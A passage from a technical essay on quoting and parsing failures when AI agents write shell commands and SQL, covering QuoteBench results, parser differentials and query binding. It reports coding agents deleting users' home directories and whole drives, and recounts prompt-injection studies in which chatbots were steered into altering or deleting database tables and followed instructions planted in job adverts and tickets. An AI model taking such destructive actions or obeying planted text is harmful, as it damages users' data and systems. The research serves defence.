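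A prompt in the repository of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, is stricter and forbids the model to use command substitution at all. The rule names `$(...)` and two related forms that also run commands, but it omits backticks, the older way of writing the same thing. Adding backticks to the list would fix the omission, but the model could still accept the rule and break it by accident. The rule describes what Bash will do with the text, while a model that puts backticks around a code name in a commit message is trying to format prose.

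The Flutter prompt also shows how easily people make the same kind of mistake. It inserts the current issue's title by running `echo $TITLE`, with no quotes around the variable. If the title contains an asterisk on its own, Bash treats it as a pattern and replaces it with a list of files before the model receives the prompt.

Advice to quote more can also cause errors. Li and colleagues cite a public report about Codex in which models put quotes around shell operators. In `sort names.txt '>' sorted.txt`, the quotes stop the shell from redirecting the output, so `sort` looks for a file called `>`. This is the reverse of structural injection, because intended structure becomes content. A useful instruction has to specify which parts of a command to quote, and the model can follow it only if it can already identify where each value begins and ends.

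Li and colleagues measured how much such advice helps in a difficult case. They told models that each command would be placed inside double quotes in another command, and added advice on escaping to some prompts. The advice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 25 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 12.5. The effect on the strongest models was small and inconsistent, ranging from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 7.1. The two weakest models gained 1.8 points each. The advice seems to have been most useful to models that could apply the rules but did not do so without a reminder.

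Other developers tell the model to write the text of an issue to a temporary file and pass only the file's name to GitHub's command-line program. The text then needs no quoting if the model creates the file with an editing tool. If the model instead uses a shell command with an unquoted heredoc marker, the shell still interprets backticks and dollar signs in the text.

### Deleted directories and drives

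Since late 2025, users of several coding agents have reported losing home directories or whole drives. In most cases it is unclear whether an interpreter misread a path or the agent issued a command to delete the wrong files, so these may not all be quoting accidents.

Bash and similar shells replace an unquoted tilde, `~`, with the path of the user's home directory. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, describes a bug report of 28 November 2025 about Claude Code. The agent had accidentally created a directory named `~`. When it later tried to delete that directory, it left the tilde unquoted, so the shell substituted the home directory and the command deleted the user's files.

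Docker does not say how the odd directory was created, but a quoting mistake could have produced it. *SC2088*, a page in the manual for the shell script checker ShellCheck, explains that the shell does not expand a tilde inside quotes. An agent that runs `mkdir -p "~/backup"` therefore creates a directory named `~` inside the current one. If this is what happened, the agent wrongly quoted the tilde when it created the directory and later failed to quote one that needed it.

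A more famous deletion followed within days, in December 2025, when a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project and the agent ran a command that deleted three project folders and `~/`, the user's home directory. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation that it had included the home directory by accident. The shell interpreted the command correctly. Docker says the reason for the agent's mistake is unknown, and neither Docker nor Willison reports another stray directory named `~` that the agent might have meant to delete.

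The best-supported case on Windows comes from the forum post *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*. A user of Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, reported asking the agent to delete some files it had downloaded. The first attempt failed because one of the programs was still running. The agent then used PowerShell, a Windows shell, to start the older shell `cmd`, and deleted about 80 gigabytes from the D: drive. Cursor's maker, relying on the user's description, replied that this sounded like incorrect quoting between the two shells, which had reduced the path to the root of the drive. It said it was already tracking the bug.

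A user reports a similar loss on 21 July 2026 with Antigravity, Google's coding agent, in a post on Google's developer forum titled *CRITICAL BUG: Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*. The user quotes the agent as saying that its delete command had ended in a single backslash, which Windows reads as the root of the current drive. A difference between shells could explain both this case and Cursor's. In Bash, a backslash before a double quote escapes it. PowerShell escapes with a backtick instead, so the backslash stays in the text and the quote mark ends the string, cutting off the path that should have followed. This is a conjecture, because neither thread shows the command as the model first wrote it, and an agent's account of its own error is weak evidence.

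Accounts of an earlier Antigravity deletion contradict one another. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) records that on 27 November 2025 the agent, while clearing a project's cache, reportedly ran a command to delete everything on the D: drive, and that Google was investigating. A How-To Geek article, also carried by the AI Incident Database, attributes the deletion to a "path parsing error", based on logs the AI had reviewed. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* says that the AI misinterpreted a command to clear the cache. The software vendor remio blames an unquoted space and gives an assumed path beginning `D:\AI Projects`, but a break at that space would leave the folder `D:\AI`, not the whole drive. If the reported command is the one the model wrote, then `cmd` parsed it correctly and the model had written the wrong path.

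The same uncertainty surrounds a group of deletions by GPT-5.6 in Codex. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, says that the model typically tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, so that it pointed to a temporary directory. It then deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux does not give the commands, but the order of Bash's stages makes such a mistake easy. This harmless line prints the user's actual home directory:

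```
HOME=/tmp/work echo "$HOME"
```

Bash expands `$HOME` before the new value takes effect, but somebody reading the line from left to right would expect `/tmp/work`. The quotes are correct, and the line contains no stray characters.

OpenAI first responded by updating the instructions it gives the model, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding further safeguards, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. By August it had also changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Such a check has to examine the path after the shell expands it. Docker describes an October 2025 deletion on Linux in which Claude Code's permission system was on but failed to detect what the command would expand to.

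## One string read by several parsers

A program that checks a command before execution can parse it differently from the shell that executes it. This is called a parser differential, and it can occur even when each program works perfectly on its own. Security researchers first studied parser differentials in depth in web certificates. Agents run into them when a command passes through a parser it was not written for.

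### Two readings of one certificate

A secure website identifies itself to a browser with a *certificate*, a signed file, usually in the X.509 format, that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser reads the name from the file and compares it with the address the user wanted. This protects the user only if the authority and the browser read the same name from the file.

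*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that programs could read different site names from the same X.509 certificate. A certificate can contain several "Common Name" entries, which hold the site's name. Programs built on the encryption library OpenSSL often used a function that returns only the first entry. Firefox used the last, and Internet Explorer accepted every name in the list. A certificate authority could therefore check one name and sign a certificate that Firefox accepted for another. Some programs also treated a null character as part of the text, while others treated it as the end.

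None of these rules is absurd. Kaminsky and colleagues thought Internet Explorer's rule was probably correct, because they knew of nothing that limited a certificate to one name. OpenSSL's documentation explained how to read the whole list of names, but the researchers found no project that did so.

In the mailing list message *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, Sassaman (2011) wrote that the main companies affected had fixed most of the encoding problems before the public talk in 2009. He considered the method more important than the findings. The method is to give two implementations the same input, compare the parse trees they build, and treat each difference as a possible flaw.

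### Why parsers disagree

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, traces 18 parser differentials to their causes. It also cites older cases, including a flaw in a web shop program from 2000. Some differentials come from ordinary programming errors, and others arise because two programs disagree about where a field ends or simplify a web address in different ways.

Sometimes the specification leaves the question open. Under the JSON standard, for example, the names in an object should be unique but do not have to be. Consider this object:

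```
{"file": "a.txt", "file": "b.txt"}
```

One decoder may keep `a.txt` and another `b.txt`, and both comply with the standard. If a harness used one decoder to run a call and another to log it, the log could name the wrong file.

Sassaman and colleagues made equivalent parsers a principle of secure design for programs that exchange messages. Equivalence can be hard to establish because no algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they accept the same strings. Such an algorithm exists for deterministic grammars, which a parser can follow without guessing, so Sassaman and colleagues recommended keeping message formats that simple.

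Ali and Smith argue that this test checks the wrong property, because two parsers can accept the same string and build different trees from it. Testing whether two grammars build the same trees is stricter but, surprisingly, easier. Replacing each grammar rule A → w with A → [w] adds brackets to every string that show its parse tree. Two grammars then build the same trees exactly when their bracketed versions produce the same strings, and an algorithm can decide this for any two context-free grammars.

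Such results are of limited use for shells. The effect of a Bash command depends on variables and on the files in a directory, which no grammar of the command describes. Many programs have no written grammar, and Ali and Smith found one that parsed its input with the search tool `grep`. Many differentials also involve malformed input that both parsers should have rejected. Researchers therefore often look for differentials by running programs on many generated inputs. *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025) presents a new method of this kind.

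A more practical remedy is to use the same parser to check the input and to act on it. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues describe a flaw in Android, where one program verified an app's signature and another installed the app, but the two read the package differently. A phone could therefore install contents that the first program had never verified. The fix included using one parser for both steps.

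### Commands that two programs parse

Agents often work on remote machines or in *containers*, isolated environments with their own files. The program `ssh` runs a command on another machine, as in this line:

```
ssh server "echo $HOME"
```

The local shell parses the line first and replaces `$HOME` with the path of the user's local home directory. The server then prints that path. With single quotes, the local shell would pass `$HOME` on unchanged, and the server would print the path of the user's home directory on the server. Neither version causes an error.

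The first shell also removes the quotes. In `ssh server cat 'Meeting notes.txt'`, it passes the file name to `ssh` as a single argument. But `ssh` joins its arguments with spaces and sends them as one string, so the remote shell receives `cat Meeting notes.txt`, and `cat` looks for two files. The name needs a second layer of quotes for the remote shell.

One layer of quoting is enough for `docker exec`, which runs a program in a container, because Docker passes the argument vector on without using a shell. But if the command starts a shell inside the container with `sh -c`, that shell parses the command string again. To quote correctly, the model has to account for how each program forwards its arguments, which is not visible in the command line.

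The first parser need not be a shell. Many software projects have a build file listing commands that a server runs after each change, often in a format called YAML:

```
run: echo "Fix issue #12"
```

In YAML, a space followed by `#` begins a comment, and quote marks in the middle of a value are ordinary characters. The shell therefore receives only `echo "Fix issue` and reports an unclosed quote, although the full command would work at a terminal.

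The `ssh` errors can occur even when both machines run the same version of Bash, because the second shell parses the text the first one produces. The writer of the command therefore has to plan for both.

### The wrong shell

A model can also write a command for a different shell from the one that runs it. In February 2026 a user of the Cursor editor described this in a forum post, *Windows 11*, about an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on a Windows machine. Whenever the user asked for a commit with a long message, the agent first tried a command that built the message with a Bash heredoc, which the Windows shell rejected. It then ran `git add` and `git commit` separately, which worked.

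The first command had a quoted heredoc marker, which was correct for Bash, but Bash was the wrong interpreter. Neither PowerShell nor `cmd` supports Bash's heredocs.

The user lost only some time and tokens, because the shell rejected the command instead of running something else. A member of Cursor's staff called the behaviour a bug and suggested a standing rule telling the agent to write PowerShell syntax. One later reply says Cursor seems to have fixed the problem, and another says it has not.

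### Separating the command from its path

A failed command may have been wrong when the model wrote it, or a program may have damaged it on the way to the shell. Li and colleagues designed QuoteBench to distinguish these two causes. It has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, renaming files in bulk and committing to Git. Each family contains one harmless control task and three tasks with hazardous text. One of the hardest tasks is to write a file with exactly two lines, which include a backslash, both kinds of quote mark, `$(pwd)` and the word `date` in backticks. The obvious `echo` command with double quotes would run `date` and end the string too early.

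The model gets one attempt to write a single Bash command, which the test harness runs in a fresh directory. A validator then checks the outcome, such as the exact bytes of a file, the arguments a program received or the Git history. Any command that produces the right outcome passes. Li and colleagues tested the validators on 197 corrupted versions of correct outcomes, made for instance by changing one byte or adding a stray file, and the validators rejected them all.

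The experiment varies the prompt and the way the harness runs the reply. One prompt states that Bash will execute the reply exactly as written. The other differs only in a sentence saying that the reply will go between double quotes in `bash -c "..."`, a command that starts another shell to run the quoted text. This second prompt contains no advice on quoting. The harness stores each reply and runs it both directly and inside this wrapper. Since the reply is the same in both runs, any difference in the outcome comes from the added parser.

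A simple command shows what the wrapper can do:

```
echo "Dear Ana" > note.txt
```

Run directly, it writes a greeting to a file. Inside the wrapper it becomes

```
bash -c "echo "Dear Ana" > note.txt"
```

The quote mark before `Dear` now closes the quotation that began before `echo`. The outer shell passes `echo Dear` to the inner shell as its command and `Ana > note.txt` as a separate argument, which the command never uses. The inner shell prints "Dear", creates no file and exits with a success status.

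### The same reply with and without the wrapper

Li and colleagues ran the full comparison on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba at their default settings in July 2026. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Model | Written for direct use, run directly | Same replies, run in wrapper | Written for wrapper, run in wrapper | Same replies, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
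| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 of the 56 tasks when it wrote its replies for direct execution and they were run directly. The same replies passed only 17 tasks when run inside the wrapper, a drop of 64.3 percentage points. When the prompt mentioned the wrapper, the model wrote new replies that passed 51 tasks there, a gain of 60.7 points.

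The wrapper does great damage, but the model makes up for nearly all of it if it knows about the wrapper. An ordinary benchmark would miss this because it would compare only the 53 with the 51, and a loss of 3.6 points suggests that the wrapper hardly matters. As the last column shows, the replies adapted to the wrapper passed only 31 tasks when Bash ran them directly, because nothing removed the extra escaping.

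Adding the wrapper to unchanged replies lowered the eight models' scores by 55.4 to 73.2 points. Of the 415 replies that worked directly, 123 still worked inside the wrapper. Scores on the harmless control tasks also fell, by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands too. When the models were told about the wrapper, six regained 30.4 to 60.7 points, Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dropped another 5.4 points.

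Recovery also depended on how visible the hazard was. Success rose by 50 points on tasks that involved writing JSON, where the prompt contains the awkward text, but fell by 12.5 points on tasks that involved finding files by pattern.

The path can change which model passes more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed one more task than GPT-5.6-sol when both wrote for direct execution, but 18 fewer when both wrote for the wrapper. This was the only clear reversal. Four other pairs also switched order, but the models in each pair were only one task apart on at least one path.

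To check whether the wrapper was realistic, Li and colleagues sent the replies written for direct use through a real `ssh` connection. The losses matched the wrapper's for seven models and differed by one task for the eighth. They also wrote 42 new hazardous tasks and kept them private, in case models had seen the published ones. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 73.8 and 76.2 points on these. Pasting replies from six of the models into a JSON string without escaping them caused a similar loss, of 51.8 to 66.1 points, but there was no loss with a proper JSON encoder.

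The wrapper is also easy to repair. When it escaped each reply before inserting it, all 448 replies had the same outcome as under direct execution. Saving each reply as a temporary script and running the script worked equally well. But only someone who knows the wrapper exists and controls it can make these repairs. Li and colleagues examined the source code of six public agent systems and found several ways of running a command, including a new shell for each command, a persistent shell session, a temporary file and an argument vector without a shell.

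### Failures that look like success

An agent usually puts its command in a field of a tool call. Li and colleagues tested this separately with six models, without an added wrapper. The models passed 85.7 to 98.0 percent of tasks when they used the tool call, compared with 95.4 to 99.3 percent when they wrote the command as plain text. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2.6 points higher with the tool call and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 10 points lower, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

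Many failures produced no error. When a program finishes, it returns an *exit code*, a number that is zero if the program detected no error. Li and colleagues ran the commands with both Linux and macOS versions of the standard tools. Between 23.4 and 47.0 percent of the failed executions returned zero, depending on the tools and the form of the reply. An agent that relies on exit codes would carry on with a wrong file or commit.

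The script checker ShellCheck does not solve this problem either. It flagged 34.6 percent of the replies that failed only inside the wrapper, and 11.4 percent of those that still worked inside it. The missed replies were correct Bash as written, and ShellCheck checked them without the double quotes that the harness would put around them.

Li and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which two models filled in structured operations instead of writing shell commands. The models passed 25 of 36 attempts, compared with 35 of 36 when they wrote commands for the same tasks. The most common error with structured operations was copying the prompt's delimiters into the text, so the wrong text arrived even though no shell had misread it.

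### Have frontier models solved quoting?

The best results support the view that they have. At their best settings, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 passed all 56 tasks inside the wrapper when they were told about it, and GPT-5.6-sol passed 55. More reasoning can help a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39.3 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 94.6 percent at its highest, using about eight times as many tokens. Cheaper models scored far lower, the lowest at 14.3 percent.

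The perfect scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of four or five settings with one attempt per task. At the 95 percent confidence level, even 56 successes in 56 independent attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5 percent.

Lack of information limits models more than lack of skill. When a model was not told about the wrapper, extra reasoning barely changed its success rate there, which varied by at most 5.4 points across any one model's reasoning settings. In another test, GPT-5.6-sol quoted well for the parser it was told to expect. Li and colleagues told it that its reply would go between single quotes, and its replies passed 53 tasks in a single-quoted wrapper but only 10 in a double-quoted one.

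A cautious model could write some commands so that they work both directly and in the wrapper. In the example with Ana, single quotes around the greeting would have done this. But for any model, at most 35.4 percent of the replies that worked directly also worked in the wrapper.

Evidence from agent sessions also suggests that many parse errors arise on the path between the model and the shell. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls and found parser or quoting error messages in 709 of them. Of these, 426 were parse errors from Bash or Python. The study attributed 306 of the parse errors to that path, 84 to the model's own text and 36 to a nested command. In 253 of the 306, software had cut the command short before it reached the shell.

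Each of those 306 errors was reported to the agent as a fault in its own text. An agent that believes such a message will start rewriting a correct command. In 231 cases, the shortest wrapper delivered the command unchanged, and only the longer wrapper in that session altered it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* therefore recommends that developers test each step of a harness separately.

The optimistic view is thus nearly right about the strongest models when they know which parser will read their text, but their commands may still not reach that parser intact. If models continue to improve and harnesses do not, a growing share of the remaining errors will come from the path between model and parser.

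### Small error rates over a long run

A rare error can become likely over a long task. Suppose each command independently has probability *p* of containing a quoting error. The probability that a run of *n* commands has no such errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per command | 10 commands | 100 commands | 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
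| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

A model that quotes 999 of every 1,000 commands correctly will therefore probably make at least one error in a run of 1,000. The 84 parse errors that the October study attributed to models' own text amount to 0.18 percent of its shell calls. At that rate, a run of 100 commands has a 16 percent chance of containing such an error, and a run of 1,000 has an 83 percent chance. Counting all 709 error messages raises the rate to 1.5 percent and the chance for a run of 100 commands to 78 percent. Both rates leave out errors that produced no message.

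The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption here. Cursor's agent failed on every long commit message, and a folder with a space in its name can cause an error each time a command mentions it. If errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs have none, so the formula overstates how many runs are affected. It also treats all errors alike, although an agent can often recover from a syntax error with one more attempt, while an unnoticed wrong file may spoil everything built on it.

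QuoteBench doesn't provide a realistic value for *p*, since three-quarters of its tasks contain deliberately hazardous text. Li and colleagues chose the task families because similar commands had gone wrong before, and they state that their results don't measure how often such failures happen in use. GPT-5.6-sol failed 3 of the 56 tasks under direct execution. If it failed everyday commands at that rate, two-thirds of 20-command runs would contain an error. The October study's rate gives about a quarter, even with all 709 messages included.

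It is also unclear how many everyday commands pass through a second parser. Five of the 17 public incidents that Li and colleagues collected involved one, but people rarely report nested commands that work.

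## Database queries written by a model

A program can avoid quoting values in a database query by sending the query with placeholders and sending the values separately. How much this helps an agent depends on which parts of the query the model writes.

### Parsing before the values arrive

Programmers call such a query a *prepared statement*. The surname program would send PostgreSQL this text:

```
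INSERT INTO customers (surname) VALUES ($1);
```

The `$1` is a *placeholder* for a value that will come later. PostgreSQL parses the query into a tree in which `$1` is a single leaf. It looks up the table, finds that `surname` is a text column, and treats the missing value as text. The tree is complete before the database receives a surname.

The program then *binds* a value to the placeholder by sending `O'Brien` in a second message. This message includes the value's length, so the apostrophe doesn't mark where the name ends. The database converts the value to the right type and runs the query. The SQL parser never processes the surname, so it can't alter the parse tree. The program can then bind `Smith` to the same statement without the database parsing it again.

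Binding also fixes the unquoted date that a database evaluated as a subtraction. If a program binds `2026-12-05` to a placeholder that PostgreSQL compares with a date column, PostgreSQL converts the value to a date. It returns an error for a value that isn't a valid date.

node-postgres' *Queries* explains that the library binds parameters by sending them to the server along with the unaltered query text. Documentation for programmers tends to describe binding as substitution, which can sound like pasting. libpqxx's *Statement parameters*, for example, says that the call substitutes the first value where it finds `$1`. Some other libraries only imitate binding by escaping the values and pasting them into the query text themselves, so the protection is only as good as their escaping.

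*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the effect of binding. Its example query looks up a user by name and also requires a fixed password. The paper proves that for every database and every bound name, the query returns only users with that password, so the bound name cannot bypass the password condition.

### What cannot be bound

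A placeholder can stand only for a value. The database needs table and column names to finish the parse tree, so a program can't supply them afterwards. The same is true of operators, keywords and sort direction.

Trying to bind a column name can fail silently. If a program sends `ORDER BY $1` and binds `surname`, the database sorts by the word "surname", which is the same for every row. The rows come back in no particular order, usually without an error. Gadgil and colleagues proved that quoting is wrong in this position, because it turns the column name into a string constant even when the input is harmless.

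A developer who wants the user to choose the sort order has to keep a list of permitted choices. Ordinary code can translate "newest first" into `ORDER BY day DESC` and reject anything not on the list. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows a tool for agents that works this way, using lists of allowed values and validating column names through a separate parameter type.

Some tools insert table and column names directly into the query text. Google's open-source MCP Toolbox gives agents access to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It offers ordinary parameters for values and "template parameters" for table and column names. Its documentation warns that template parameters are more vulnerable to injection. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15829*, a prebuilt forecasting tool in the Toolbox inserted column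 names into its query without escaping them. The Toolbox could restrict queries to certain datasets, but it checked only one of the parameters and never the finished query.

Even a bound value may still be parsed inside the database. The SQL operator `LIKE` compares text with a pattern in which `%` stands for any run of characters. If a customer searches a shop for `100% cotton` and the program binds this as the pattern, the results can include "100 metres of cotton". The query has the correct parse tree, but `LIKE` treats the `%` in the value as structure.

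### One request, three designs

Suppose a shop employee asks an agent, "Show me O'Brien's orders since 1 December." Developers have three common ways to let the agent query the database.

In the first design, the developer writes the query and the model fills in the values:

```
SELECT id, day FROM orders WHERE surname = $1 AND day >= $2
```

The harness gives the model a tool with two fields, and the model sends `{"surname": "O'Brien", "since": "2026-12-01"}`. An apostrophe has no special meaning inside a JSON string, and the harness binds both values as query parameters. Google's documentation recommends this type of tool and gives an example that looks up a flight by airline and flight number.

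In the second design, the model writes the query but supplies the values in a separate list:

```
{"query": "SELECT id, day FROM orders WHERE surname = $1 AND day >= $2",
 "values": ["O'Brien", "2026-12-01"]}
```

The software vendor Deepline has a PostgreSQL tool that takes one SQL statement and a list of values to bind. The query text shows where each value belongs, which provides the template that is missing when a model writes a whole command. This also simplifies the test with the surnames Smith and O'Brien, because the two query texts should match. But the model can still write the surname into the query and leave the list empty, or put the values in the wrong order.

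In the third design, the model writes everything as one string:

```
{"query": "SELECT id, day FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O''Brien' AND day >= '2026-12-01'"}
```

The Cloud SQL tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* has a single field for SQL, which may contain several statements, and no separate field for values. The model therefore has to write values into the SQL itself, doubling any apostrophes and putting quotes around any dates.

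| Failure | Developer's query | Model's query, separate values | Whole query from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apostrophe ends the surname early | Impossible | Only if the model writes the name into the query | Possible |
| The database reads the date as a subtraction | Impossible | Only if the model writes the date into the query | Possible |
| The model supplies the wrong value | Possible | Possible | Possible |
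| The query uses the wrong table or condition | Only through the developer's error | Possible | Possible |
| The tool cannot answer an unforeseen question | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The third row includes an error that binding makes possible. A model trained on a lot of SQL may supply `O''Brien` as the value, because that is how the name appears in queries. The database will then search for a name with two apostrophes and return no orders.

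The last row shows why developers keep using the other two designs. If the employee next asks which products O'Brien returned, the fixed query cannot answer. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server is a compromise that accepts no SQL from the model but offers seven general tools, such as `read_records`. The model fills in fields, and ordinary code builds a query from them. Microsoft says it chose this design because the complex queries users most want from an AI are also the most likely to contain subtle errors. In a blog post, Microsoft (2026) calls SQL generated from ordinary language "the SQL injection of the agentic age". The comparison is loose, because a query with a subtle error usually has exactly the parse tree the model wrote.

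### A correct apostrophe in a wrong query

Suppose the model uses the second design and writes `day > $2` instead of `day >= $2`. Both values are bound correctly, but the answer leaves out any order placed on 1 December. The database has no record of the employee's question, so it cannot detect the mistake.

*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that use a language model to turn questions into SQL. In one example, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to write a query for the Italian name of the set containing the trading card "Ancestor's Chosen". It correctly escaped the apostrophe by doubling it. But the card belongs to two sets, and the query compared the set code with `=`, which expects a single value. SQLite used the first code and ignored the second without raising an error.

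Errors of this sort were far more common than quoting errors. Of 6,136 queries that Shen and colleagues could reliably judge on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large databases, 47.8 percent contained at least one error. The systems returned the wrong columns or expressions 383 times and chose the wrong tables 212 times, but left out quotes only 10 times, all in queries by the older GPT-3.5. The missing quotes typically belonged around table and column names, which binding cannot protect. These models are now old, and current ones should do much better on both kinds of error.

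One error is the reverse of an injection, because SQLite treats a column name in double quotes as text if no such column exists. If a model misspells `surname` and writes `WHERE "surnme" = $1`, SQLite compares the word "surnme" with the parameter's value, such as `O'Brien`. The two don't match, so the query returns no rows and no error.

Shen and colleagues ran every query on SQLite, so quoting errors may be more common on other databases. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark covering many SQL dialects, found that errors in syntax and function use made up 56.4 percent of failed queries for Druid and 57.4 percent for Teradata. This category includes unsupported functions and invalid type conversions as well as quoting mistakes, so these figures are only an upper limit on the share caused by quoting.

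Models usually seem to use placeholders when they write application code. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared application code by open-weight models with answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models used parameterised queries in 88 percent of samples, against 50 percent for the human answers. Pattern matching found SQL built by joining strings in 12 percent of the human samples and none of the models'. The database tasks had only 52 samples from models and 16 from people, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that the interface is often the obstacle, because a model that would use a placeholder in a program can't do so when its tool accepts only a query string.

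Checking whether a query is right requires a separate record of what the user meant. Gadgil and colleagues have a model translate the same question twice, preferably in different styles, and then try to prove that both queries return the same rows for every possible database. If one query selects O'Brien's orders with dates `>` 1 December and the other uses `>=`, the proof fails, and the program searches for a small database on which the queries return different rows. Random test data would reveal the difference only if it included an order by O'Brien on exactly 1 December.

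Agreement between the two queries is good evidence that they are correct, but both may rest on the same misreading of the question. No algorithm can decide for every pair of queries whether they are equivalent. SeQLean ignores duplicate rows and does not support `LIMIT`, which restricts the number of results.

### Prompt-to-SQL attacks

Security research on databases and language models has mostly studied people who deliberately make a model write harmful SQL. In the standard early work, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job website with a chatbot that used LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. The chatbot turned visitors' questions into SQL and ran it through an account that could read and change every table.

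With LangChain's default prompt, a visitor could change somebody's record or delete a table just by asking the chatbot. Pedro and colleagues added instructions that forbade changes to the data or access to other users' information, and found ways around both restrictions. They also planted instructions in a job advertisement, which the chatbot read when another visitor asked about jobs. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times against GPT-3.5. Every attack succeeded in every run, except for one that worked in only 60 percent of runs on one of the two chatbot designs. Most of the attacks also worked on other models of the time, including GPT-4.

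Today's models are harder to manipulate, so these rates are out of date. Pedro and colleagues call the attacks prompt-to-SQL injections, but they involve only prompt injection, like the attack that von Hippel and Miyazono mention, so binding the values would not have stopped them. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, nevertheless lists parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation as countermeasures to malicious SQL from a model. The last two address the problem much more directly, because the harmful part of such a query is its structure.

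In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) revisit classic web flaws in applications that use language models. Their discussion of SQL injection relies on Pedro and colleagues, and their own experiment concerns web requests, not databases. They conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself.

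A query can have the correct parse tree and still disclose data to the wrong person. In one public case, a shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a function that looked up the order. Nothing checked whether the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. A fixed query with a bound order number would have returned the same data. The query was well formed and contained the right value, but the application should have refused to run it for that person.

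### Two reference servers

In 2025, researchers disclosed flaws in two database servers that Anthropic had published to demonstrate MCP. Both servers passed SQL from an agent to a database.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a flaw in Anthropic's SQLite MCP server, which put unchecked input into SQL statements. Developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the archived demonstration was out of scope, and no patch was planned. The code had always carried a notice that it was not intended for production.

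Trend Micro describes an agent that stores customers' support tickets. An attacker can write a ticket that ends its own database entry early and adds a second one, which contains instructions for the model that later reads the tickets. The structural injection thus leads to a prompt injection. The apostrophe in an ordinary ticket, such as "the printer can't connect", would probably cause a syntax error in such a query, as the one in O'Brien's surname did.

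The proposed repair lets the tool accept a list of parameters along with the query, which turns the third design into the second, but it works only if the agent uses the list. Trend Micro also suggests rejecting any query that contains a semicolon, to stop an attacker from adding a second statement. This check would also reject a correct query that ends in a semicolon or contains the ticket text "paper jam; please help".

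Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a different problem in the PostgreSQL server. To prevent changes to the data, the server opened a read-only transaction (a group of statements that the database handles as a unit), ran the agent's query and then cancelled the transaction. But it accepted several statements in one query, so one statement could end the transaction and the next could change the data.

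Datadog's patch sends the query as a prepared statement with an empty list of values, so it binds nothing. It relies instead on the rule that a prepared statement can contain only one statement. The database enforces this rule with its own parser, so semicolons inside a string do no harm. Anthropic fixed its source code in May 2025, but the published package was still unpatched that August, when it had about 21,000 downloads a week.

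The one-statement rule helps, but a pasted value can still change the conditions of a single statement, as in the example of the stored cards. The documentation of postgres-mcp, another server for agents, claims "No SQL injection" because its protocol allows only single statements, and also cites 23 rules that check the parse tree. The one-statement rule alone does not justify that claim. Checking only the query's first word is weaker still. Akamai describes a server for the Pinot database whose validator tested only whether a query began with `SELECT`, so a query could read any table.

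### What the account permits

A database also checks whether the account that sent a query has permission to run it. This check does not depend on how the model came to write the query, so it limits the damage from quoting errors, bad judgement and prompt injection. Pedro and colleagues include restricted permissions among their four defences.

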